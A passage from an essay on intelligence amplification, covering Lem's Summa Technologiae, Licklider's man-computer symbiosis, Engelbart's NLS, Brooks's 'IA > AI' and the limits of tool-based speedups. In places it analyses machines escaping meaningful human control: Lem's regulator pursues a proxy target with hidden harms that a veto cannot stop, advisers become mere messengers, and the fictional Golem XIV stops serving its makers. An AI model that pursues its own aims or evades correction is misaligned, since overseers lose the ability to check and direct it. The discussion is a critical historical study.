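4. The advisers test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the animals have not taken the baldness remedy.
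5. The machine promotes the medicine. Over time both mutations become common, and the birth rate falls.

Nobody concealed anything, because the machine reported the correlation and had no information about genes. Lem therefore thought such harm could occur without malice. A machine only needs to have a target, search for anything that correlates with reaching it, and not investigate causes. After a hundred years, he wrote, it might turn out that achieving prosperity had caused every sixth child to grow a short tail. Or it might have made the population less intelligent, because intelligent people make a society harder to regulate.

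Ashby's solver has a similar weakness, since it guarantees only that its test gives the right reading. Lem's example also shows that a veto achieves little against a machine that keeps searching. The advisers can reject one arrangement, but the machine moves on to the next and may settle on one whose harm they cannot see.

Lem admitted that the example was crude, though he thought thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, made it less improbable. The advisers in the example were also rather careless. They knew about the correlation, and if it was strong enough for the machine to detect, they could have looked for its cause in human records instead of in animals. But they would have to do this for every correlation the machine used, out of the millions in a society. Lem thought that in most cases they would not know whether to intervene. If they intervened too often, the machine would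 no longer regulate anything. He added that it was unclear whose interests such a board would represent.

### Does the amplifier extend its user or replace one?

Lem concluded that no black box should rule a society. Scientists could use black boxes to model social processes and explore questions too complex for a person alone, but the decision and the plan of action "should always remain in human hands". Besides the danger of hidden harm, he argued that a society's goals change, so even a regulator that people had designed to suit them would eventually be working towards something they no longer wanted.

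This is close to the programme of augmentation, but Lem undermined it at the end of the same chapter. He cites a 1966 study of chess players in those closing pages, so he must have written at least part of them after the first edition.

Lem first considered the effect on science. When people can solve a problem themselves, the machine assists by doing the counting, fetching information and serving as "prosthetic memory", much like Bush's memex. When they cannot, it gives them a finished theory. Lem doubted that they could read it. A theory of society might have more variables than anyone can keep in mind, and each simplification would leave something out and still be too hard. He compared the reader to a king in a fairy tale who asks a sage for knowledge. The sage brings a library on camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books, and the king finds every version too complicated.

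Supervising a machine that runs the economy raises the same problem. Lem argued that there is no point in building such a machine if it can handle no more variables than a person can. If it can handle more, a person cannot judge its results unaided and will have to consult another machine. When the two machines agree, the supervisor is only a messenger carrying tape from one to the other. When they disagree, the supervisor can only toss a coin. Lem imagined a law against building any coordinating machine whose results people cannot assess, but called the idea pure fiction because a growing economy would need such machines anyway.

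Lem assumed here that judging an answer takes as much ability as finding one. It often takes much less, as with the predicted position of Neptune, but his argument is stronger for economic plans, which are much harder to check.

The coin toss is less convincing. Lem himself explained that two machines could disagree because they weighted conflicting interests differently. A supervisor who could see those weights could do better than toss a coin, because deciding whose interests should count for more is a political choice that does not require the machine's computing power. But the weights are hidden in a black box, so people would have to open it at least far enough to see them to keep a real part in the decision.

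Lem did not think that Ashby's amplifier would replace scientists. He wrote that it selects among possibilities, whereas a scientist first has to guess that a possibility exists, as physicists did with quantization. He wanted help with science but expected the amplifier to fall short there. He feared its use in administration, where he expected it to succeed, and he considered ruling machines the form it would most likely take.

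Lem suggested that even a machine that only gives advice could end up in charge. People would keep the right to overrule it, but whenever they did, they might find that its plan would have turned out better. After several painful lessons, humanity could become like a well-behaved child who always listens. In a note to a later chapter, Lem allowed that an intelligence amplifier might help the human mind past a limit it could not cross alone. But in most of his examples, the machine extends its user's abilities only on problems the user already understands, and people decide in name only on the problems they don't understand.

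The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław* describes *Summa* as the key to Lem's fiction, and one of his stories takes up the same question from the machine's side. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Golem XIV, a computer that the American military built to plan strategy, has lost interest in the job and gives two lectures, one about humanity and one about itself. It eventually stops communicating, and nobody knows why. Lem said that curiosity was the only trait Golem shared with people.

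Golem can explain itself, which the steel mill's brain could not, and it has the kind of inhuman personality that *Summa* had allowed for. But it is neither a rebel nor a regulator, and it has no user. It decides what to tell its listeners and when to stop talking. In *Summa*, the machines keep running the economy whether or not anyone understands them, and Lem did not worry there that one might simply stop. A story is not evidence about real computers, but in this one Lem questions whether something far more intelligent than its makers would keep working for them.

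### What critics and machine learning have made of it

The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed *Summa* in 1964 under the title "Information and Utopia". *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018) describes the decades-long quarrel that followed. Kołakowski found a technocratic ideology in the book and mocked its title, an allusion to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*. Lem replied that he was no more an ideologist of technocracy than a man in a dinghy at sea is an ideologist of oars. He had said that only another technology could cure the terrible effects of technology because he believed it was true, not out of enthusiasm. Wikipedia's *Summa Technologiae* reports that he removed a chapter on art from later editions because of Kołakowski's criticism.

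The charge is half right as a description of the chapter on intelectronics. Lem argued against government by machine more carefully than most of its opponents have. But he also believed that a complex civilization would need such machines. His only remedy for a machine that people cannot supervise was another machine, which left him close to what he was warning against.

In 1991 Lem returned to the dispute in an essay called "Thirty Years Later". He thought events had vindicated his prediction of "phantomatics", his name for virtual reality, which Kołakowski had not taken seriously. The essay therefore does little to help judge the amplifier. Lem did restate the conviction behind the whole book, that engineers would find in biology an "inspirational gold mine" for future designs, and this is the idea behind the ciliates. He later admitted to "triumphalism", because the virtual reality of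 the 1990s was to his phantomatics roughly what a steam-powered three-wheeler of 1769 is to a new Mercedes. In *Lem's Opinion* he made a more modest claim for the book, comparing it to a climber's guide to the Alps, which describes the peaks without claiming that anyone will reach them all.

Opinions differ on how well the chapter has lasted. The *Summa Technologiae* page on Lem's official website quotes a *New Scientist* article that lists artificial intelligence among the things Lem got right or even predicted. Majewski thinks this part of the book has aged worst, because computers developed in a completely different direction. He also reads *Summa* as a utopia that assumes people are rational. But rationality does not help much in this chapter, because the advisers who approve the tooth medicine have a sensible reason at every step.

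Majewski published that verdict in 2018, and it now looks too harsh. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits Lem with seeing that evolved, fuzzier systems would do better than systems of hand-written rules, which is broadly what has happened. A large language model such as AMIE gets its abilities from training, and its engineers can use it without being able to say how it reached a particular diagnosis. Lem also described the perceptron, an ancestor of these models, as an important step towards machines that could read. It was a device with randomly connected artificial neurons that learned to recognize simple shapes such as digits and letters.

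Lem was wrong about much of the engineering. Today's black boxes run on ordinary digital computers, not on ciliates or chemical solutions. He wrote that nobody could program a black box with an algorithm, but engineers write out the training procedure in full and the computer follows it exactly, though they cannot interpret the resulting system. Training on human writing also let them avoid the long artificial evolution that Lem had worried about. He thought that a chess master's grasp of the whole board allowed shortcuts that no machine could take, but chess programs now beat every human player.

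Lem's largest mistake about the amplifier was to expect that it would not explain itself. He wanted a machine that put nothing into words, and he assumed that nobody could question a black box about the consequences of its decisions. A doctor can ask AMIE why it suggests a disease and get an answer in ordinary prose, which gives the doctor more information than Lem's advisers had. But the explanation is another output of the same black box, so the doctor has to judge it just like the diagnosis.

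## Why did Licklider and Engelbart choose partnership with computers?

Licklider expected machines to outthink people eventually, and he wanted to make good use of the years before that happened. Engelbart thought people handled hard problems badly because they were poorly equipped for them. Neither chose partnership out of fear of what machines might do alone. Both wrote within a few years of Ashby's paper, but they had more modest machines in mind than Ashby or Lem did. Their machines would look things up, calculate, draw and rearrange while a person did the thinking.

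### What Licklider did all day

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took the word "symbiosis" from biology. Only one species of insect pollinates the fig tree, and its larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. Licklider hoped to couple people and computers about as closely. The comparison somewhat overstates how much people need computers, since the fig tree can't reproduce without its insect but a scientist can still work without a computer, only more slowly.

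Computers in 1960 were hard to think with because a programmer had to foresee every alternative. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. It prints twenty feet of numbers, which give him only a tactic to test by simulation, and by then the battle is over. Licklider wanted the computer to respond as fast as a colleague would, and to help while a person was still working out the question.

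Licklider also wanted evidence that partnership with computers would improve anyone's thinking. He could find no time-and-motion study of technical work, so he kept a log of his own work in the spring and summer of 1957. He soon had to make the log less detailed because record-keeping had become his main activity. He concluded that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them. For example, he once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so it took him several hours to convert their figures. He then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

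This is thin evidence. Licklider observed only himself, and he hoped he was not typical. The 85 per cent he counted as preparation may also include some real thinking, because someone has to decide how to make six different measurements comparable. Even if the figure is right, a machine that did all the preparation instantly would make him only about seven times as fast. Licklider also noticed from his log that, to "an embarrassingly great extent", he had been choosing what to attempt by whether the clerical work was feasible. This may matter more, because a machine that made clerical work easy would also change which problems he took on, an effect that a calculation of time saved leaves out.

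### Who was to do what

Licklider thought people and computers would work well together because they were good at different things, and he divided the work between them accordingly. People can change their plans when they learn something new, but they are slow and make mistakes. Computers were fast and accurate but could do only what their programs provided for.

| Part of the work | The person | The computer |
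|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sets the goals and asks the questions | Answers questions |
| Hypotheses | Thinks of them | Turns them into models and tests them on data |
| Data | Says roughly what is relevant | Finds it, transforms it and plots it |
| Results | Chooses the criteria and judges | Makes elementary statistical evaluations |
| Surprises | Deals with rare situations and gaps in the program | Runs the routines it has |

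Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", which is a weaker commitment than augmentation needs. He also gave the computer some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but only with "a clearly secondary status". That part of the division has not lasted well, since the diagnostic AI system AMIE outperformed the doctors who used it.

Licklider distinguished the partnership he proposed from two other arrangements. In older machinery, the mechanical parts only extended a person's arm or eye. In some large control systems of the 1950s, engineers had aimed for full automation, and operators did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiotic.

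Licklider's symbiosis is hard to separate from a semi-automatic system. Most of the jobs he gave people were ones no machine of 1960 could do, and he wrote that handling rare situations was already one of the operator's main functions. As machines improve, a partnership on these terms could become a semi-automatic system without anyone redesigning it.

### Ten years or five hundred

Licklider thought it "entirely possible" that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of the functions people considered exclusively human. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, and making similar mistakes. Licklider avoided an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" by conceding the distant future to machines alone. The word "other" shows that he counted himself among the enthusiasts.

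Licklider based his case for partnership on the years before machines could think on their own. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote, and he expected those years to produce the most creative and exciting thinking in human history.

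The Air Force's date was too early, so the interim has already lasted much longer than fifteen years. But Licklider gave no reason to prolong it. If people should take part because machines can't yet do the work, that reason no longer applies once machines can. Someone who wants a permanent partnership needs another argument, such as Lem's view that people should keep making the decisions about their society.

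### What the partnership would need

The equipment for such a partnership did not yet exist. Licklider thought a large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve only one person, so many people would have to share its time. He pictured that in ten or fifteen years a network would link "thinking centers", each combining a library with a shared computer. Storing the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars. He therefore proposed storing only the numerical data and references and leaving the rest in books, which he considered beautifully engineered.

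The computer would also have to find things the way people ask for them. Licklider liked Edward Fredkin's "trie memory", which stores a name letter by letter along a branching path, so names with the same beginning share the first part of the path. If a search for "Egan, J. P." finds nothing, "Egan, James" is only a step or two away.

People communicated with ordinary computers through an electric typewriter at best. Licklider wanted a desk surface on which person and machine could both write and draw, and a wall display for teams. He also wanted speech recognition, partly because generals and company presidents could hardly be taken away from their work to learn to type. He reported that several organizations would gladly try to build a recognizer for 2,000 words within five years, a timeline that proved far too optimistic.

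Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to partnership with computers. People give each other goals, whereas programmers had to give computers the exact steps. Someone traveling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, doesn't write down every turn beforehand but keeps working toward the destination. Licklider saw two ways to bring computers closer to working from goals. Programs could learn to devise their own procedures for reaching a goal, or users could call up ready-made routines by name and string them together as the work required. He thought the second approach was simpler and that researchers had neglected it.

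A program that takes a goal and works out the steps is partway to being an autonomous system, even if a person chose the goal. A person using ready-made routines still chooses every step, and Engelbart went on to build this kind of machine.

### A person and his tools as one system

Engelbart read Bush's article on the memex in 1946, while serving as a Navy radar technician in the Philippines. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, he decided in 1950 to spend his career on something that would benefit humanity. He saw that even very able people were making little progress against problems such as hunger and cancer, and he expected the problems to get worse faster. Helping people solve problems in general seemed to him a better use of his time than working on any one of them.

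Engelbart (1962) argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, that a person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". Ashby had assumed the opposite. Engelbart thought people could improve most through the tools and habits they think with. He hoped for gains as large as those in travel since horses and sailing ships, though he had no measurements to support this.

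Engelbart's unit of analysis was a system he called H-LAM/T, for a *human* using *language*, *artifacts* and *methodology* in which he is *trained*. Language includes both the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for them. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Methodology is the way a person organizes his work, and training makes him skilled enough for the other three to be useful. A person with good eyes and hands still has to learn to drive in traffic, and Engelbart thought people would also have to learn to use a computer.

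People solve large problems in small steps, and Engelbart described how the steps fit together. Writing an important memo, for example, involves planning, developing the subject matter, composing, producing a copy and distributing it. Composing involves writing words, which takes pencil strokes and, in turn, muscle movements. A higher-level "executive" process determines which steps to use and when. Some steps happen entirely inside the person and some entirely inside a machine, but most of what people do in a working day combines the two.

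An improvement in a low-level step can therefore change the higher-level work that depends on it. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader attached. When the user ran the reader over a line of old text, the machine would type it out again. The writer could then put down thoughts in any order, assemble a new draft from pieces of the old one, and keep track of a more complicated argument. Once people could do that, other small tools that had seemed pointless might become worth having. Word processors now let people write this way, although it is less clear that their arguments have improved.

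### Where Engelbart put the intelligence

Engelbart asked where the intelligence is in a computer that does something impressive. A programmer can break the program down into statements, and the statements into simple machine commands. A designer can show how registers and adders carry out the commands, and how simple circuits make up the adders. Engineers and physicists can continue through transistors to the behaviour of particles. None of these levels contains an intelligent part. Engelbart concluded that intelligence comes from organization, or "synergism", in which parts working together achieve more than the sum of what they do separately. He thought human intelligence arose from nerve cells in the same way.

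Colleagues had joked that Engelbart was looking for Ashby's intelligence amplifier. He first rejected the term because he wanted to match people's existing intelligence better to their problems, not make them more intelligent. He changed his mind because he came to think that language, tools and methods organize a person's abilities at a higher level, so the combination can be more intelligent than the person. Ashby had placed the added intelligence in the machine, but Engelbart wrote that "what possesses the amplified intelligence is the resulting H-LAM/T system."

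Engelbart defined amplification by comparing the system only with an unaided human, so even a doctor who just copies AMIE's diagnoses would qualify. He didn't compare the system with the machine alone, probably because no machine of 1962 could have done the work he was describing.

In Engelbart's main example, an architect designs a house on a hillside with the help of a computer, which Engelbart calls a "clerk". The architect chooses the excavation, the walls and the position of the building, and the clerk redraws the scene each time without proposing anything itself. When the architect asks about glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

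Later in Engelbart's report, a fictional demonstration shows a more advanced computer clerk that checks a written argument for inconsistencies and points out weaknesses. It also adds labels to help its users, who used to add them so that the computer could navigate the argument. So even in this imagined system, the computer was taking over some of the judging that Licklider had reserved for people.

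### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart suspected that the tools people use to handle symbols outside their heads affect how they think, not only how fast they write. He could not easily test this with better tools, so he tried a worse one by tying a pencil to a brick. The test sentence was "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

| Method | Time for the sentence |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
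| Ordinary pencil | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, writing large | 42 seconds |

The brick more than tripled the writing time, and the writer could make up some of the loss only by making the letters bigger. Writing the passage twice tired the hand. Engelbart then asked how civilization would have developed if all pencils had been like this. He thought governments and businesses would probably have kept records in a very different form, which would have changed the structure of society. He also thought the effort of writing long arguments would have discouraged people from trying new concepts.

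The timings support only the first step of this reasoning, that awkward tools make writing slow and tiring. They cover one sentence written by an untrained hand, and they do not measure thinking. The rest of the reasoning is speculation, though it agrees with Licklider's admission that he avoided research involving too much clerical work.

### Using the tools to improve the tools

Licklider could soon fund the idea as the first head of the computing office at ARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. The office began funding Engelbart's work at the Stanford Research Institute in early 1963. Robert Taylor, whom the Computer History Museum describes as Licklider's protégé, supported Engelbart first from NASA and later from ARPA. Engelbart wanted to use computers for more than mathematics. In a funding proposal of March 1962, which the Doug Engelbart Institute's *MouseSite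 Archive* summarizes, he argued that a computer could manipulate any symbol in any way someone could describe.

Engelbart decided to augment computer programmers first, because it is relatively easy to tell whether a program works and because his own researchers spent much of their time programming. He recommended that a group of four to six people work on getting better at the programming their research required. Each improvement would help them make the next one, an approach known as "bootstrapping". The Doug Engelbart Institute still compares the expected benefit to compound interest.

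The result was the oN-Line System, or NLS. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes the system when it was just starting to run on its fourth computer. Twelve screens, most of them in the researchers' offices, shared one computer, whose disk held 96 million characters. Each workstation had a keyboard, a mouse and a handset with five keys. By pressing the handset's keys in combinations, like chords on a piano, the user could type short commands with one hand while pointing with the other.

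The researchers kept their plans, programs, notes and reports in NLS. They broke every text into numbered statements arranged as an outline, so that 3E4 was the fourth item under 3E. A user could ask to see only the top levels, only the first line of each statement, or only the statements in which "memory" occurred within four words of "allocation". Skilled users changed the view several times in a few seconds. Engelbart and English report that people disliked reading text in this form at first but came to prefer it. NLS did not answer questions and, like the memex, left its users to draw the conclusions.

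Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco on 9 December 1968. About a thousand people watched for 90 minutes as he edited text, followed links between documents and worked on a shared page with colleagues at the laboratory in Menlo Park, who appeared in a corner of the screen. A leased line connected him to the computer, which was also in Menlo Park. The audience gave him a standing ovation, and people later called the demonstration "the mother of all demos".

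### What the laboratory measured

The demonstration proved that the system worked and that its inventor could use it impressively, but it could not show how much the system improved anyone's ability to solve problems.

English and his colleagues at the laboratory tested several pointing devices. They asked eight people who knew the system to select small targets on a screen, starting each time with the right hand on the keyboard. These users were faster and more accurate with the mouse than with a light pen, a joystick or a pivoting arm. But three beginners did better with the light pen than with the mouse, and also with a knee-operated lever, which they didn't have to reach for. English warned that the results applied only to the devices tested. Engelbart and English estimated that the five-key handset became worth using after about five hours of practice.

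These results concern manual skill, and comparable tests of whether people planned or programmed better with NLS are much harder to find. Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but by 1962 he wanted only enough method to recognize an improvement and compare innovations. He wrote that if no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time to bring in more science. This was a sensible way to build something quickly, but the people judging whether gains were obvious had also built the system, used it all day and believed in it.

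Engelbart and English acknowledged that using themselves as subjects had tailored NLS to a team that develops computer systems, though they hoped others could adapt all or part of it. Even if NLS made its builders much more effective, that would not show that it could do the same for diplomats or doctors, whom Engelbart had also wanted to help.

### The laboratories that wanted to build minds

ARPA's computing office also funded artificial intelligence research, including Marvin Minsky's group at MIT and John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford. Licklider saw no contradiction in this, because he expected partnership with computers to be useful before thinking machines arrived.

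The two kinds of laboratory also shared technical interests. Engelbart's 1962 report discussed the work of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written programs to simulate human thought. Their programs stored information in lists in which each item showed where to find the next, and Engelbart recognized the principle of Bush's trails. He expected their methods, and similar ones by McCarthy, to be of considerable value for augmentation, and his advanced clerk would have needed them.

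Engelbart disagreed with artificial intelligence researchers about what computers were for. According to a much-repeated story, Minsky told Engelbart that his group was going to make machines intelligent, and Engelbart asked what they were going to do for the people. The wording may not be exact, but the question sums up Engelbart's complaint. An artificial intelligence researcher could have answered that intelligent machines would do a great deal for people, as Lem's scientists hoped, but Engelbart wanted the people themselves to become more capable.

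Augmentation lost the competition for institutional support, at least at the Stanford Research Institute. Many of Engelbart's staff left in the 1970s, and in 1976 the institute put Bertram Raphael, an artificial intelligence researcher, in charge of the project. A year later the institute sold NLS to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, and Engelbart went to work there.

### Why the mouse spread and the training did not

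Many of the people who left, including English, went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, as did Taylor. By 1973 Xerox had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, which influenced Apple's Macintosh and, through it, Microsoft Windows. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* remarks that the industry spent twenty years unknowingly implementing ideas Engelbart had demonstrated in the 1960s, while mostly ignoring his larger vision. People got the mouse, the windows and the links, but not the handset, the structured way of writing, or a programme for retraining themselves.

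The Doug Engelbart Institute says that research and "market forces took a very different trajectory" and fell far short of what Engelbart had made possible. The institute is an interested party, and its statement describes what happened more than it explains why.

The most familiar explanation, that buyers wanted something they could use immediately, fits the handset fairly well but the mouse less well. After five hours of learning the handset, a user could still type faster on an ordinary keyboard, and gained only by combining the handset with the mouse. But beginners in English's tests did better with the light pen than with the mouse, and the mouse still won. *The Mouse and the Desktop* calls the mouse "as big and clumsy as a bar of soap" for drawing, so in that use it seems rather like the brick. People will evidently learn an awkward device if it doesn't take long and they soon notice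 the benefit.

Andries van Dam, a computer scientist who was in the audience in 1968, later said that everybody thought the demonstration was fantastic "and nothing else happened". Most people were still working on teletypes, which printed on paper, and NLS was too far ahead of them. That may explain why so little followed at first, but not why the methods didn't spread in the 1980s, when screens and mice were becoming common.

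Engelbart's employers are also partly to blame. Tymshare sold NLS as an office service called Augment and gave him little room for research. Executives at McDonnell Douglas, which bought Tymshare in 1984, expressed interest in his ideas but never committed the money or staff, and he retired in 1986. However, the Alto was already four years old when Tymshare took over, so personal computing had gone in another direction before he worked for either company.

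The change from shared to personal computers probably mattered more. One person can buy a mouse and benefit from it the same day. Numbered statements and shared files are most useful when everyone in a group adopts them, so somebody has to persuade the whole group to change how it works. Figures showing how much better a trained group performed would have helped, but Engelbart's laboratory had put off collecting them.

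In 1962, Engelbart wrote that new equipment normally reaches the market slowly, in versions not very different from what people already have, and that people change their habits a little at a time. He hoped a research programme could speed this up by developing the tools together with the ways of using them. Personal computers still spread largely in the gradual way he had described.

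## Must an amplifier be intelligent itself?

Some intelligence amplifiers need very little intelligence of their own. Engelbart's NLS made people quicker at handling text without suggesting what to write. AMIE, which can also serve as an amplifier, suggests diagnoses that doctors have missed. It is harder to say which amplifiers need more intelligence, because people mean at least three different things when they call a machine intelligent.

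### Three properties that people run together

People who call a system intelligent sometimes mean that it can pick good answers from large sets of possible ones in many kinds of problem. Sometimes they mean that it is autonomous, working without a person. And sometimes they mean that it has aims of its own, which nobody gave it and which it would keep pursuing even if its users wanted something else.

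A machine can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat runs a heating system for years without a person, but it selects only between on and off, and somebody else sets the temperature. Ashby's solver would select among an enormous number of economic arrangements and work alone, but its designers would set its target. Lem's fictional Golem XIV has all three properties and is useless as an amplifier because it no longer serves anyone.

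It is hardest to detect whether an amplifier has aims of its own. The badly chosen target of Lem's economic regulator would have looked much like a hostile aim to anyone living under it. The difference matters mainly for how to fix the problem, because people can correct a target they set themselves.

Keeping the properties apart exposes a bad argument on each side. The argument that an amplifier must be intelligent, and is therefore as dangerous as an autonomous superintelligence, uses "intelligent" in two different senses. It is also a mistake to conclude that a machine is safe because it wants nothing, since Lem's regulator wanted nothing and was still dangerous.

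### Five machines compared

| Machine | Who sets the goal | Where answers come from | Who or what tests them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The user, by entering a sum | A fixed rule | The user, if anyone |
| Search engine | The user, by typing a query | Pages other people wrote, which the engine ranks | The user, by reading them |
| Chess engine | The rules of chess and the programmers | The engine's search through possible moves | The engine, by looking ahead, and then the game itself |
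| Proof checker | Whoever states the theorem | Whoever writes the proof, person or machine | The checker |
| Language model | The user, within limits its makers set | The model | The user, another program, or nobody |

A cheap calculator scores higher than the homeostat on Ashby's measure. When it multiplies two seven-digit numbers, it selects one answer out of about 10¹⁴, which is a selection of 46.5 bits, while the homeostat reached at most 18.2. Hardly anyone would call the calculator intelligent, though, because it handles one narrow kind of problem by a rule that somebody worked out in advance.

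A search engine covers nearly every subject, and it selects more of what users read than they tend to notice, since few of them look far down the list of results. But it mostly retrieves what other people have already written, so users still have to recognize an answer and apply it.

A chess engine finds moves that no human player would. The same program can play a whole game by itself or advise someone who is studying a position, depending on how people use it. It also doesn't seem to have any attachment to winning. A programmer could reverse the scores it gives to positions, and it would search just as thoroughly for losing moves.

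A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a mathematical proof written in a programming language. Its users choose the theorem and can supply the proof themselves. The checker still amplifies their ability, because they can rely on proofs too long for anyone to check by hand.

Only the language model generates new answers on almost any subject. The methods for testing its answers are also the least settled, so a doctor has to judge AMIE's suggestions.

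### Ashby and Engelbart give different answers

Ashby's answer is yes by definition, because if intelligence is the power to select well, whatever amplifies selection has some. Krippendorff adds that such an amplifier typically has one part that generates options and another that selects among them by a criterion from outside. Information circulates between the two parts until an option meets the criterion. People contribute their own intelligence by choosing the criterion and building the machine.

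By this definition, even a gardener's sieve is slightly intelligent, which is not a problem if intelligence comes in degrees. The proof checker Lean is a harder case. Ashby admired geniuses for rejecting bad ideas, and Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it only follows fixed rules.

This is because most of the selection can happen before the checker sees anything. Suppose only one of the 10¹⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 symbols proves a certain theorem. Picking it out takes about 565 bits of selection. If a program finds it within a thousand attempts, the checker's verdicts have narrowed the choice by only about 10 bits, and the other 555 came from the program's ability to write plausible proofs. A simple checker is therefore enough only when a capable person or machine proposes the candidates.

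Ashby's definition also fits some useful tools badly. Most people can't multiply two seven-digit numbers in their heads, but they can on paper. The paper holds the intermediate figures, without selecting anything, while the person follows a rule learned at school.

Engelbart can easily account for the paper, because he thought the intelligence belonged to the organized whole of person, tools and methods, so no single part has to be intelligent. He also had a broader idea of what the whole should achieve, counting faster and better comprehension as increased capability, along with faster and better solutions. A tool that helped someone understand a situation therefore augmented them even if it didn't solve a problem.

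Even if no part of an intelligent system needs to be intelligent, some parts may be. Engelbart attributed intelligence to organization, and a language model is an organized whole made of simple operations, so by his reasoning it could be intelligent. Clinicians using AMIE scored lower than AMIE alone, so it would be odd to credit all the intelligence in that case to the combination.

Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, goes further than Engelbart and argues that intelligence and creativity emerge from the interaction itself as it unfolds over time. Davis draws on programs that sketch with an artist, where each new line responds to the last. The idea is plausible for these programs, but it explains much less about a model that solves a problem from a single prompt, because that involves hardly any interaction.

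### Brooks's bet on the person

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, cared less about where the intelligence was than about which arrangement worked better. In *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (1996), he summed up his view as "IA > AI", arguing that at any given level of technology, a person with a machine can beat a machine that imitates a person.

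Brooks's laboratory at the University of North Carolina built displays on which chemists could examine and move models of molecules. One system also had a mechanical arm that let a chemist feel the forces as a drug molecule approached a protein. The computer calculated the forces, and the chemist decided where to try next. This amplifier did not have to imitate a mind because its calculations followed the laws of physics.

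The simple argument for Brooks's claim is that a person working with a machine has the same technology as the machine alone, so the pair must win if the person adds something and spoils nothing. The second condition is the difficult one, because a person who rejects good suggestions makes the pair worse. Brooks also meant his claim to hold at every level of technology, but it can hold only while the person has knowledge the machine lacks, or better judgment about something. His chemists did, given the chemistry and computers of the time, but better technology can change that.

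### How much a machine can save without thinking

Licklider's log can be used to estimate how much an unintelligent machine could speed up someone's work. He put 85 per cent of his "thinking" time down to preparation. If a machine did all of that preparation instantly, a job that took him 100 hours would take 15, so he would work at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. This calculation is this report's, not Licklider's, but computer designers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times as fast.

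| Preparation becomes | The whole job becomes |
|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 4.3 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | 6.3 times as fast |
| Instant and free | 6.7 times as fast |

Most of the benefit comes early, and after that even enormous improvements in the machine add little speed. To do a 100-hour job 20 times as fast, Licklider would have to finish it in 5 hours, so the machine would have to take over 10 of his 15 hours of real thinking by proposing ideas or judging them.

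The limit depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. If preparation took up 70 per cent of his time, the limit would be 3.3, and at 95 per cent it would be 20. If checking the machine's work added 5 hours to the 15, the gain would fall from 6.7 to 5. But some limit exists whenever the machine does only the preparation and the thinking takes as long as before.

### Tools that change the thinking

The thinking may change. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi wrote his algebra in words. In one of his problems, a square and ten of its roots make thirty-nine. To find the root, he halves the ten to get 5, multiplies that by itself to get 25, adds the 39 to get 64, takes the root, which is 8, and subtracts 5 to get 3.

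In modern notation the problem is *x*² + 10*x* = 39. If letters also stand for the known numbers, the equation becomes *x*² + *bx* = *c*, and the formula *x* = √((*b*/2)² + *c*) − *b*/2 solves every problem of this type. Al-Khwarizmi needed six separate types of equation, which symbols and negative numbers reduce to one. With symbols, a student can rearrange the equation, see how the quantities depend on each other, and ask questions that are very hard to put in words.

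Algebra is therefore not subject to the limit of 6.7, because it shortens the 15 hours of thinking as well as the 85 of preparation. A page of algebra has none of the three properties, since it proposes nothing, does nothing without a reader, and has no aims.

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead offered a partial explanation in 1911, when he wrote that civilization advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. On that account, a person using algebra also hands over part of the thinking, but to a routine that they carry out themselves and can inspect. Notation is hard to rely on, however, because nobody knows how to invent another one as useful as algebra on demand. Algebra also took centuries to develop, and every student still needs years to learn it.

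Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen thought machine learning could help. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), they contrasted handing a problem to a computer with using a computer to acquire new concepts to think with. Their main example was a program for designing typefaces, which had learned from a large collection of fonts to describe each one by a short list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for ordinary fonts from the average for bold ones gave a direction that made any font bolder. Simply thickening the strokes would clog the spaces inside letters, but the program had learned from real fonts to keep those spaces open, as designers do. A user could explore directions like this one and begin to treat them as ideas.

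Carter and Nielsen offered demonstrations but did not measure whether anyone became a better designer. Their example is also modest, since type designers understood boldness long before computers existed. But the distinction gives augmentation a demanding test, which is whether people still have the new idea after the machine is gone. It also mixes the two kinds of amplifier, because a capable machine may have to discover the concept, but a person can then use it with a pencil.

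### Is Otto's notebook part of his mind?

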